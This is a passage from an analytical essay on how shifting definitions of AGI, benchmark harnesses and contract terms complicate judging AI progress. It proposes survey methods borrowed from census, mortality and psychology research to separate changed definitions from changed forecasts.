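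Astra came out eight months after her reply, and each part of the charter's wording still allows two readings:

| Words in the charter | Easier reading | Stricter reading |
|---|---|---|
| "highly autonomous" | Works alone for long stretches | Needs no human for important decisions |
| "systems" | Many specialised AIs together | One general AI |
| "outperform humans" | Beats an average person | Beats people who do the job for a living |
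| "most" | More than half of all tasks | More than half of working hours or wages |
| "economically valuable work" | Work done at a computer | All paid work, including physical work |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills routine gaps in its instructions and keeps working if the user doesn't reply, but waits for an answer before making consequential decisions. A good employee does the same, so the waiting hardly counts against the model's autonomy.

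The evidence on "outperform" is weaker. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, and 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data science tasks. The company lists no human scores for these tests, so the figures alone don't show whether Astra beats the people who do such work. The 35% success rate that OpenAI estimated for its agents on four-to-eight-hour research tasks is more direct evidence, because an employee with that rate would not be outperforming colleagues.

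Ball and Cotra may therefore agree about most of what AI can do and still disagree about what "most" and "outperform" mean. Cotra says she wouldn't argue much with someone who calls AGI a vague term. She proposes another milestone, a population of AIs that could maintain and copy itself indefinitely if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and expects that many people who say AGI is already here would find her forecast crazy. If she is right about them, some people who think AGI has arrived expect slower progress than some who think it hasn't.

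### Forrester's criteria from 2025

The advisory firm Forrester published its definition of AGI before claiming that AGI had arrived. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. It also described four stages, beginning with "competent" AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies these criteria to Astra and concludes that the first stage has arrived.

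According to Forrester, Astra is "just barely over the thresholds" for two of the three abilities. It loses what it has learned when a session ends, and it collaborates unreliably.

The first stage is also easier to meet than Forrester's definition of AGI, which requires software to act autonomously and across domains. A competent AGI only has to work "within a specific domain under close supervision", so a system can reach the first stage without meeting the definition. The first stage also includes carrying out related tasks over several days, and Forrester's article gives no evidence that Astra can do this.

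Forrester sells research and advice, and its article ends by inviting clients to read the full report and book a session. Forrester tells them that the first stage came a year earlier than anyone thought possible, although its own forecast was 2026 to 2030. Its claim is better than Huang's because readers can check it against recorded criteria, but it does poorly against them.

### Gary Marcus's standard

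Forrester accuses Marcus of unfairly changing the standard for AGI. It says he helped develop one definition but then shifted the debate to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence.

Marcus had denied this kind of charge in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, around the start of 2025. He wrote that he still used his definition from May 2023, which requires a flexible, general intelligence whose resourcefulness and reliability are at least "comparable" to a human's. Around May 2023, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also proposed concrete tests of whether an AI can explain the plot and the characters' motives in a film or a novel, cook competently in any kitchen, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can verify.

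These tests partly support him. Few people can formalise a proof, so his standard included at least one ability beyond the ordinary adult from the beginning. But his general definition sets no threshold for reliability "comparable" to a person's, so he could interpret it more strictly each year without changing the wording. He also co-wrote the 2025 definition that Forrester mentions, which made his standard easier in one respect, because it excludes physical skills and so drops the kitchen test.

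Marcus objects that the scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig declared AGI in October 2023 by changing the definition to fit existing models. Judging models by an older definition prevents this. Marcus also lists the economic definition in OpenAI's charter as a later departure from the company's phrase "generally smarter than humans", which he dates to February 2023. But OpenAI published the charter in April 2018, so it can't have adopted that definition in response to the models of 2023.

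### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

Much of the excitement about Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, then plan a solution. People can solve all the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI-designed features to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense conversations that are too long to fit.

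| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. The article also corrects a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

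Which of Astra's scores is fairer depends on whether "Astra" means the model alone or the model together with OpenAI's memory features. The two scores differ by 36 points at maximum effort. People don't forget their train of thought after each move, so the adapter makes Astra's situation more like theirs. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with nothing but its own notes, and only the Standard harness tests all companies' models the same way.

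ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than people, so this result is evidence of technical progress. Astra is less efficient when measured by cost. Its maximum-effort run in the adapter cost $17,332, enough to pay human testers for more than 1,300 attempts at a game.

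ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was not there yet, according to TNW (2026). When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the open-ended real world. ARC Prize therefore did not raise its standard after Astra succeeded.

A weakness of ARC Prize's approach is that it builds each new test around whatever AI still can't do, so passing one test leads to another. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. Many people would fail those, so passing them could require more than ARC Prize's own definition of AGI does. The foundation would need to say in advance which results would count as AGI.

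### One scale for progress and threshold

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a "well-educated adult". It measures progress from 0% to 100% across ten equally weighted areas of human cognition, based on a leading theory of human intelligence. The score does not include physical skills.

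| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

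The paper sets the threshold for AGI at 100%. Someone who thinks 50% is enough would say that GPT-5 was already AGI, but by the paper's threshold it was far from it. The score rose by 30 points under either threshold, because the threshold doesn't affect the scores.

The scale can also be used to estimate how far a change of threshold moves a forecast. GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out 29 months apart, so the score rose by about one point a month. At that rate, it would reach 90% in spring 2028 and 100% in early 2029. Raising the threshold from 90% to 100% would therefore move a forecast almost ten months later, even if the forecaster's beliefs about AI hadn't changed. This is only an illustration, since progress is unlikely to be so steady. Long-term memory didn't improve at all between the two models, and the score can't pass 90% until it does.

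### Objections to the weights and the tests

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) argues against weighting abilities equally, because a slow system can still learn, but one that can't retain anything can't build on its experience. He suggests weights based partly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, such as 14% for reasoning and 6% for speed.

His weights would raise GPT-5's total to about 64% and GPT-4's to 30%. GPT-5 gains more than GPT-4 mainly because it scores far higher in reasoning and mathematics, which count for more in his example. Both totals are also higher because storing long-term memories, where both models score zero, counts for only 7%, even though his main complaint was a lack of memory.

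Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the scores at all, because excellent mathematics can then hide a complete lack of memory. He replaces the ordinary average of the ten scores *s*ᵢ with a family of averages:

AGI(*p*) = [(*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10]^(1/*p*)

When *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, the weakest areas count for more, and at *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of all ten scores. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1 and gets 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

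The geometric mean penalizes weaknesses more sensibly than a plain sum, but the result depends on how he treats a zero. A single zero makes the whole mean zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. That gives GPT-5, which scored zero on memory, a mean of 16%. If he had used 1% for its memory score instead, the mean would have been about 39%, although nobody would notice the difference between those two levels of memory.

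Fourati also argues that the 24% score is consistent with GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test on which versions of the model scored 10% to 18%. OpenAI now reports that Astra scores 95% on that test. If Astra still can't store long-term memories, it would score far lower on Fourati's measure, and the two measures would no longer agree.

All three calculations show a large improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5, of 17, 30 or 34 points. They give different remaining distances to AGI, so the choice of weights affects a forecast of AGI much more than a judgment of whether AI has advanced.

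The tests raise other problems. Reynolds notes that a model might score 70% on reasoning today and 30% tomorrow, and a single session can't reveal this. Hendrycks and colleagues describe kinds of tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and anyone may grade a model using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for companies to train models on the answers, but graders could become stricter over the years without noticing.

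The threshold may also be too high. In the paper, a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered all the tested areas, not someone who merely has a college degree, so many well-educated adults would fall short of a definition meant to describe them. The paper also warns that the total score can mislead and recommends publishing all ten scores.

### A definition with money attached

For several years, the definition of AGI had financial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. Under their contract, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed, so OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute the claim.

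The charter's wording is too vague to settle such a dispute. Willison cites a December 2024 report by The Information that the companies had agreed on a different test in 2023. Under that test, AGI would exist once OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Marcus objects that a product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent, as do Hendrycks and colleagues. A general AI could also exist for years before it earned that much, for example because competitors kept prices low.

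Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement in October 2025 so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The companies said in a joint statement in February 2026 that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

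The newest terms date from April 27, 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, which is the natural reading for the payments. That conclusion is less certain for the research methods, because the announcement does not cover them and the companies have published only a summary.

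The contract shows that one company can use two milestones under the same name. A system might meet the charter's definition without coming near $100 billion in profits, or earn that much without meeting the definition. Someone who used the contract to forecast when AGI would arrive would also have had to change the forecast when a panel took over the decision, even if no model had improved. By the time Brockman welcomed people to the AGI era, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on its technology, so the remark had less financial consequence than it once would have.

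### A raised standard or a poor test

Those who think critics keep raising the standard for AGI can point to the term's origin. AI researchers popularised it in the late 1990s and early 2000s because they wanted broadly capable machines rather than programs that only played chess. Today's models write software, help to prove new theorems and hold conversations about almost anything. They argue that whenever models pass a test, critics name another ability the models lack, and that critics will always be able to find one. They can add that some of the new demands would exclude most people, who are considered generally intelligent.

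The opposing argument is that test scores mean something different for machines than for people. A person who passes a bar exam can usually also remember a client's name, learn a firm's procedures and notice a mistake. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine with the same score can't necessarily do what such a person could. Someone who wrote an intelligence test before 2020 had little reason to require memory of the previous day, because every human candidate would have it. Adding that requirement later makes the test writer's original assumption explicit.

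Dated statements can help decide between these explanations. If critics wrote that a certain result would be enough for AGI, and then asked for more without naming anything important that the system can't do, they raised their standard. Critics who warned in advance that the result would not be enough, as ARC Prize did, have not raised theirs by asking for more. Researchers could also test a sample of well-educated adults against the new requirements. If most of them failed, the standard would have risen above human level.

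Evaluators can detect a poor test by checking how the system performs outside it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions, and Reynolds suggests repeating them after a delay with no access to the earlier session. If the scores collapse, the test measured something narrower than its author intended. An evaluator could also teach Astra a company's procedures on Monday and check whether it still follows them on Friday without being told again. If it does, and also handles ordinary jobs as well as people with similar test scores, critics who think AGI hasn't arrived would have to explain what is missing.

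## Methods from other fields for series whose definition changed

Statisticians, epidemiologists and psychologists have long compared figures collected before and after a definition changed. Their methods can be adapted to AI timelines, but each depends on an assumption that may be harder to meet with forecasts than with death certificates or patient records.

### The Census Bureau's question on AI use

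Since September 2023 the US Census Bureau has asked businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. It first asked about use "in producing goods or services". The Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) reports one of the earliest results. By September 2025 the share had reached 10%, according to the think tank EIG.

In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use in "any of its business functions", so a firm that used AI only for marketing or accounts could now say yes. The consultancy Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the results since then:

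| Date | What the question covered | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.8% |
| September 2025 | The same | 10% |
| 16 November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| 26 July 2026 | The same | 21.8% |
| 4 October 2026 | The same | 24.6% |
| 18 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2% |
| 1 November 2026 | The same | 25.0% |

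When these figures are joined into one series, AI use rises by 18 percentage points between autumn 2023 and July 2026. About 7 of those points appear where the question changed. That jump looks like 8 points if measured to the end of 2025, when the Federal Reserve (2026) put adoption at about 18%, but that includes a few more weeks of growth.

Real growth can explain very little of the step. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted a trend of 4.4 points a year to the last part of the old series. At that rate, adoption would have grown by half a point in the six weeks between the last survey with the old question and the first with the new one.

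It is less clear how to correct the older figures. The new question gave a result 1.73 times as high as the old one, or 7.3 points higher. Multiplying the 2023 figure by 1.73 gives 6.6%, while adding 7.3 points gives 11.1%. Growth from 2023 to early October 2026 is 18 points with the first correction and 13.5 with the second, and the surveys alone can't show which correction is more accurate.

Borrowing a correction from another survey can work even less well. In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is about five times the share using it in production. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) used this relationship to estimate that 34% of American firms were using AI for some purpose in early 2025. When the Census Bureau broadened its question later that year, it found only half that share. The European survey names eight technologies, which may remind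 firms of uses they would otherwise forget. An analyst who used the gap between two definitions in an AI Impacts survey to correct Metaculus forecasts could make a similar mistake.

A single correction may not suit every respondent in the same survey. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, finds that reported AI use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% in February 2026. This was an increase by a factor of 2.5, compared with about 1.8 for all firms over the same months.

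The bureau changed the wording again on October 19, 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The question still covered the same technology and explained the new name. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share answering "yes" fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, while "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Among firms that answered yes or no, however, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. Nobody has established that the new name caused the uncertainty. But a new label on an AGI question could also make some people stop answering, which would move the group's median even if nobody had changed their forecast.

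The Census Bureau could have measured both changes directly. According to Willison, each survey goes to 200,000 businesses, so the bureau could have sent the old wording to half of them for a few rounds.

### Measuring both ways at the changeover

American health statisticians did something similar when they adopted a new classification of diseases in 1999. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, took 1,852,671 deaths from 1996, 80% of that year's total, and assigned each one a cause under both the old rules and the new ones. For each cause they then calculated a comparability ratio:

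*C* = deaths under the new classification / deaths under the old classification

| Cause of death | Comparability ratio |
|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 |
| Heart disease | 0.9858 |
| Cancer | 1.0068 |
| Septicemia (blood poisoning) | 1.1949 |

The new rules cut the number of deaths attributed to influenza and pneumonia by 30%, although the deaths themselves were the same. Pneumonia often follows another illness, such as a stroke, and the new rules more often count that illness as the cause of death.

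To compare 1998 with 1999, the US health agency CDC multiplies the 1998 death rate by the ratio. Suppose influenza and pneumonia killed 30 people per 100,000 in 1998 and 22 in 1999. The published rate fell by 27%, but the 1998 rate would have been 20.9 under the new rules, so the rate measured under the same rules rose by about 5%.

A ratio can be close to 1 even when the new rules had an effect. For cancer, the new rules added deaths previously assigned to pneumonia and moved others to HIV, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. A new definition of AGI could likewise make some people's dates earlier and others' later without moving the median. Researchers should therefore compare each forecaster's two answers as well as the group's two medians.

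A forecasting survey would also need to fit and average the curves for both definitions in the same way. Anderson and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in mortality statistics, where the published lists of causes had changed along with the classification. The old list, for example, counted accidents together with the adverse effects of medical treatment. They sorted both sets of deaths into the new list's categories, so that the ratios would reflect only the new rules for coding deaths.

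The correction assumes that a ratio measured on 1996 deaths still held in 1998 and 1999, and that the certificates the researchers couldn't process in time would have shown the same pattern. CDC warns that the ratios may not suit particular age groups, races or sexes, because these groups die of different causes.

An AI timeline survey that adopts a new milestone definition would ask all its respondents, in the same wave, when they expect the old milestone and the new one to be reached. The difference between their answers would measure how much the new definition alone shifts the forecast, given what respondents currently believe. Researchers would need to measure this difference again the next time the definition changes, because the effect of wording varies over time.

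A death can be coded under two sets of rules without one result affecting the other, but a forecaster who has just written "2040" for one definition will probably have that date in mind when choosing the next. Half the respondents should therefore see the new definition first, and some should see only one definition. Comparing these groups would show whether asking for both dates changes the answers.

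Double measurement can't detect a change in how people interpret a definition whose wording stays the same. If doctors had become less likely to write "pneumonia" on death certificates, the count would have fallen under both classifications, and the ratio of the two counts might have stayed the same. Similarly, forecasters could give dates for AGI under both definitions today without revealing that they read the old one more strictly than they did five years ago.

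### Following individual records

California's Department of Developmental Services handled 634% more autism cases in 2003 than in 1987. Diagnostic standards changed several times in those years, so some of the new cases were people who would once have received a different diagnosis. *Diagnostic change and the increased prevalence of autism* (King and Bearman, 2009) estimates how many, using individual records.

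They examined the records of 7,003 people with autism who were born before 1987. All were at least eight when the standards changed in 1994, so doctors should already have diagnosed anyone who met the earlier criteria. But 631 entered the system with only a diagnosis of mental retardation, the term then used for intellectual disability, and received an autism diagnosis later.

In the years when diagnostic practices changed, the odds of gaining an autism diagnosis were 1.55 to 1.82 times as high as in 2005, the comparison year. The researchers adjusted for changes in each person's language, social behaviour and other symptoms, so worsening symptoms are unlikely to explain the difference. They then estimated how many cases the changed practices had added:

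added cases = Σ *N*ₜ × (*p*ₜ − *q*ₜ)

Here *N*ₜ is the number of people who could have gained the diagnosis in year *t*, *p*ₜ is their predicted chance of gaining it, and *q*ₜ is the same chance without that year's effect. The added cases came to 26.4% of the increase between 1992 and 2005 (95% confidence interval 16% to 36%).

Earlier researchers had compared total caseloads and concluded that California's doctors were not replacing one diagnosis with another. Individual records show that in 95% of the changed cases, the person kept the original diagnosis and gained autism as a second one. The researchers missed the change because the number of people with intellectual disability didn't fall. Aggregates can also hide changes in AI forecasts. If half the forecasters adopt a stricter definition of AGI while the other half come to expect faster progress, the median may hardly move.

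The remaining 73.6% of the increase may not be a real rise in autism, because the 26.4% estimate covers only people previously diagnosed with intellectual disability. Hertz-Picciotto (2009), in a commentary also titled *Diagnostic change and the increased prevalence of autism*, reports that younger age at diagnosis, changed criteria and the inclusion of milder cases accounted for about a third of a 12-year rise in new diagnoses. Adding that third to the 26.4% could count some cases twice, since changed criteria contribute to both.

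King and Bearman also had to assume that people born after 1987 would have gained diagnoses in the same way as the older people they studied. A later review, *Autism prevalence and the limits of diagnostic expansion*, says other studies have corroborated their findings, but the evidence it describes supports the general claim that changed diagnosis contributed, not the figure of 26.4%.

A timeline survey could apply the method by asking forecasters in every wave what they think the milestone requires, such as whether AGI has to control a robot or how often it may fail. Researchers could then take forecasters with similar expectations for AI over the next year and compare those who changed their interpretation of the milestone with those who didn't.

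The comparison assumes that the two groups' dates would have moved equally if nobody had changed how they interpreted the milestone. This may be false, because a forecaster impressed by a new model might both relax their idea of AGI and expect faster progress. The method would then count part of the shift caused by expecting faster progress as a change in definition.

### The same described systems in every wave

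People can use the same answer scale differently, which makes their answers hard to compare. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) addresses this problem. King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported having more say, although Mexican voters had recently removed a party that had governed for 71 years and Chinese voters had no such power.

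The researchers also had everyone use the same scale to rate several fictional people, described in short passages called anchoring vignettes. One describes Moses, who lacks clean drinking water, cannot vote and suffers in silence. When the researchers compared each person's self-rating with their ratings of the vignettes, the order of the countries reversed. Roughly 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated themselves below Moses.

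In the simplest version, the researchers ignore the original scale and record only where people place themselves among the vignettes. If *y* is someone's self-rating and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are their ratings of two vignettes, with *z*₁ lower than *z*₂, the new score is:

- 1 if *y* < *z*₁
- 2 if *y* = *z*₁
- 3 if *z*₁ < *y* < *z*₂
- 4 if *y* = *z*₂
- 5 if *y* > *z*₂

Someone who calls very little influence "a lot of say" will presumably rate the vignettes just as generously, so comparing their self-rating with their vignette ratings cancels out the generosity. This works only if people judge the vignettes by the same standard they apply to themselves, and if everyone understands the descriptions in the same way.

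In a timeline survey, the vignettes would describe AI systems. Forecasters would say in every wave whether each system would count as AGI and when they expect it to exist. Take an invented forecaster who answers in 2027 and again in 2029. For the work each system can do, it performs as well as the median professional of 2025:

| System | What it can do | Date given in 2027 | Date given in 2029 | AGI in 2027? | AGI in 2029? |
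|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Half of all jobs done at a computer | 2031 | 2030 | No | No |
| B | All jobs done at a computer | 2036 | 2033 | Yes | No |
| C | The same as B, for less than a professional's pay | 2041 | 2037 | Yes | Yes |
| D | All jobs, including physical ones, for less than a worker's pay | 2055 | 2048 | Yes | Yes |

If the forecaster dates AGI by the easiest system they count as AGI, the published date moves from 2036 to 2037 because they no longer count system B. The later date looks like a small loss of confidence in AI, even though the forecaster now expects every system sooner than before.

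The table gives all four dates needed to split the change. The technical shift moves the forecast three years earlier when measured on B and four years earlier when measured on C. The definitional shift moves it four years later with the 2029 information and five years later with the 2027 information. The forecaster wrote down the 2041 date for system C in 2027, before adopting the stricter standard, so nobody has to reconstruct it from memory.

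The descriptions must be precise enough to keep their meaning for years, which is why the example fixes the professional standard at its 2025 level. A forecaster's idea of AGI may include something the list leaves out, such as long-term memory, so researchers should test the descriptions on a small group and add systems where needed.

Forecasters might judge a system they only read about more leniently than a real one, because a short description mostly lists what the system can do. Including some typical failures in each description would make the two judgements more similar.

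### Rating the past again

Organisational researchers ran into changing standards when they evaluated workplace training. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager (1976), in *Measuring Change and Persistence in Human Affairs*, distinguish three reasons why someone's answer to the same question might change:

| Type | What changes | Example from AI forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | The thing being measured | AI improves, or the forecaster expects it to improve sooner |
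| Beta | The calibration of the scale | "Reliable" comes to mean failing once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in 100 |
| Gamma | The concept itself | AGI comes to require long-term memory |

Beta and gamma changes are both forms of silent reinterpretation. One proposed test for gamma change compares how answers to different questions were related before and after respondents' training. In an AI survey, gamma change might appear as dates for AGI becoming more closely related to dates for long-term memory and less closely related to dates for coding. The method needs questions about abilities that forecasters associate with the milestone, whereas Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey asked about specific tasks.

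Health researchers use a more direct method called the then-test. After treatment, patients rate their current health and re-rate their health before treatment, using their present standard for both. Suppose a patient rated her energy 5 out of 10 both before and after treatment, which suggests the treatment did nothing. If she now rates her earlier energy 3, her energy improved by two points, and her standard rose by the same amount.

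The then-test relies on patients remembering how they felt before treatment. Geoffrey Norman, a researcher in medical education, argued in 2003 that they may instead start from how they feel now and work backward from a belief about whether the treatment helped. A patient who expects treatment to work would report an improvement even if there had been none.

Memory would be an even bigger problem if researchers asked forecasters in 2029 what date they would have given in 2027 for AGI as they define it in 2029. To answer, forecasters would have to disregard everything they had learned about AI in those two years. Researchers could at least test their memory by asking them to recall their actual 2027 forecasts and checking the answers against the record. If many remembered wrongly, their answers to the harder question would deserve little trust.

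Doctors cannot re-examine a patient's fatigue from last year, but AI researchers can record a model at work and show the recordings to forecasters in every survey wave. Suppose forecasters in 2027 rate a current model 40 out of 100 for closeness to AGI. In 2029, they rate a new model 50 and the recordings of the old one 25. The gain is 10 points if we compare the original ratings, but 25 points by the 2029 standard, because the higher standard lowered the old model's rating by 15 points.

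Forecasters may also rate the old model lower just because they see it beside a much better one. Showing some forecasters only the old recordings would help measure this effect, though they would still remember the newer models they use at work.

### Concepts that shift with experience

Psychologists have tested one reason standards might shift. For *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, the share of blue dots fell gradually from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned them about the change or offered them money to be consistent. Other participants likewise began to judge more faces threatening and more research proposals unethical as clear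 examples became rarer.

The psychologists also ran the experiment in the other direction, and people's idea of blue narrowed when blue dots became more common. Impressive AI is becoming more common too. If the same happens with AI, people should become stricter about which machines count as intelligent.

Judgments of AI failures should shift in a similar way. As serious mistakes become rarer, people may start to count smaller ones as serious and conclude that AI is still far from general. Both effects would move forecast AGI dates later even if forecasters expected the same technology.

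The experiments are evidence against the suggestion that a year with chatbots made researchers read the milestones more loosely in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. If it made them read the milestones more strictly instead, the 13-year shift in the HLMI forecast understates how much their beliefs about AI changed.

The comparison is loose, however. People in the experiments made hundreds of quick judgements about things in front of them, while forecasters judge an imagined system once every year or two and have never seen an undisputed example of AGI. The experiments suggest a direction for the change, which a survey with fixed descriptions could test.

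### A survey that combines the methods

A forecasting organisation could combine these methods by surveying the same 1,500 AI researchers and experienced forecasters every year. In each wave, 1,000 of them would:

1. give a date for AGI under a definition whose wording stays the same;
2. give dates for about six described systems and say which would count as AGI;
3. rate recordings of two old AI models for closeness to AGI;
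4. forecast two test results due within a year, on tasks that won't change.

One group of regular respondents would see descriptions of AI systems, and half of that group would answer the AGI question before seeing them and half afterwards. The other 500 regular respondents would answer only the AGI question. If the two groups' AGI dates moved differently, the descriptions were probably influencing people's answers. The organisation would also survey 300 new people each year to check whether the regular respondents had become unusual through practice or because others had dropped out.

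If the organisation wanted to change its definition of AGI, everyone in the group of 1,000 would forecast a date under both the old and new definitions that year, in random order. The organisation would keep asking the old question for at least one more wave, because the gap between the two sets of dates could change.

With 1,000 respondents, the share who count a system as AGI has a margin of error of about three percentage points. A fall from 60% to 50% would therefore be easy to detect. Each explanation for a changed AGI date predicts a different pattern:

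| Explanation | Dates for the described systems | Systems that count as AGI | Ratings of old recordings | Date for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters expect faster progress | Earlier | Same | Same | Earlier |
| Forecasters read AGI more loosely | Same | More | Higher | Earlier |
| Forecasters read AGI more strictly | Same | Fewer | Lower | Later |
| They expect faster progress and read AGI more strictly | Earlier | Fewer | Lower | Could move either way |
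| The organisation adopts a harder definition | Same | Fewer under the new wording only | Same under the old wording | Later under the new wording only |
| The respondents are different | Same among those who stayed | Same among those who stayed | Same among those who stayed | Moves only when newcomers are included |
| Forecasters habitually say "20 years away" | Same | Same | Same | One year later every year |

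The forecasts of test results would show whether AI's recent performance surprised the people who now expect faster progress. If it didn't, they may have changed their minds about something further in the future, such as how much AI will speed up research.

The patterns will be less tidy in practice, because forecasters can change their dates for different reasons in the same year. If researchers have individual answers, they can split each person's change before averaging. They should also report how often someone's AGI date differs from their date for the easiest system they count as AGI. If the two are often decades apart, people are probably dating AGI by some standard that the descriptions don't capture, and the split won't be reliable.

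The descriptions would still be useful after a company built one of the systems. If most respondents had said for years that system B would count as AGI, researchers could ask them whether the real system does. Those who said no would have to name something it lacked or accept that their standard had changed.
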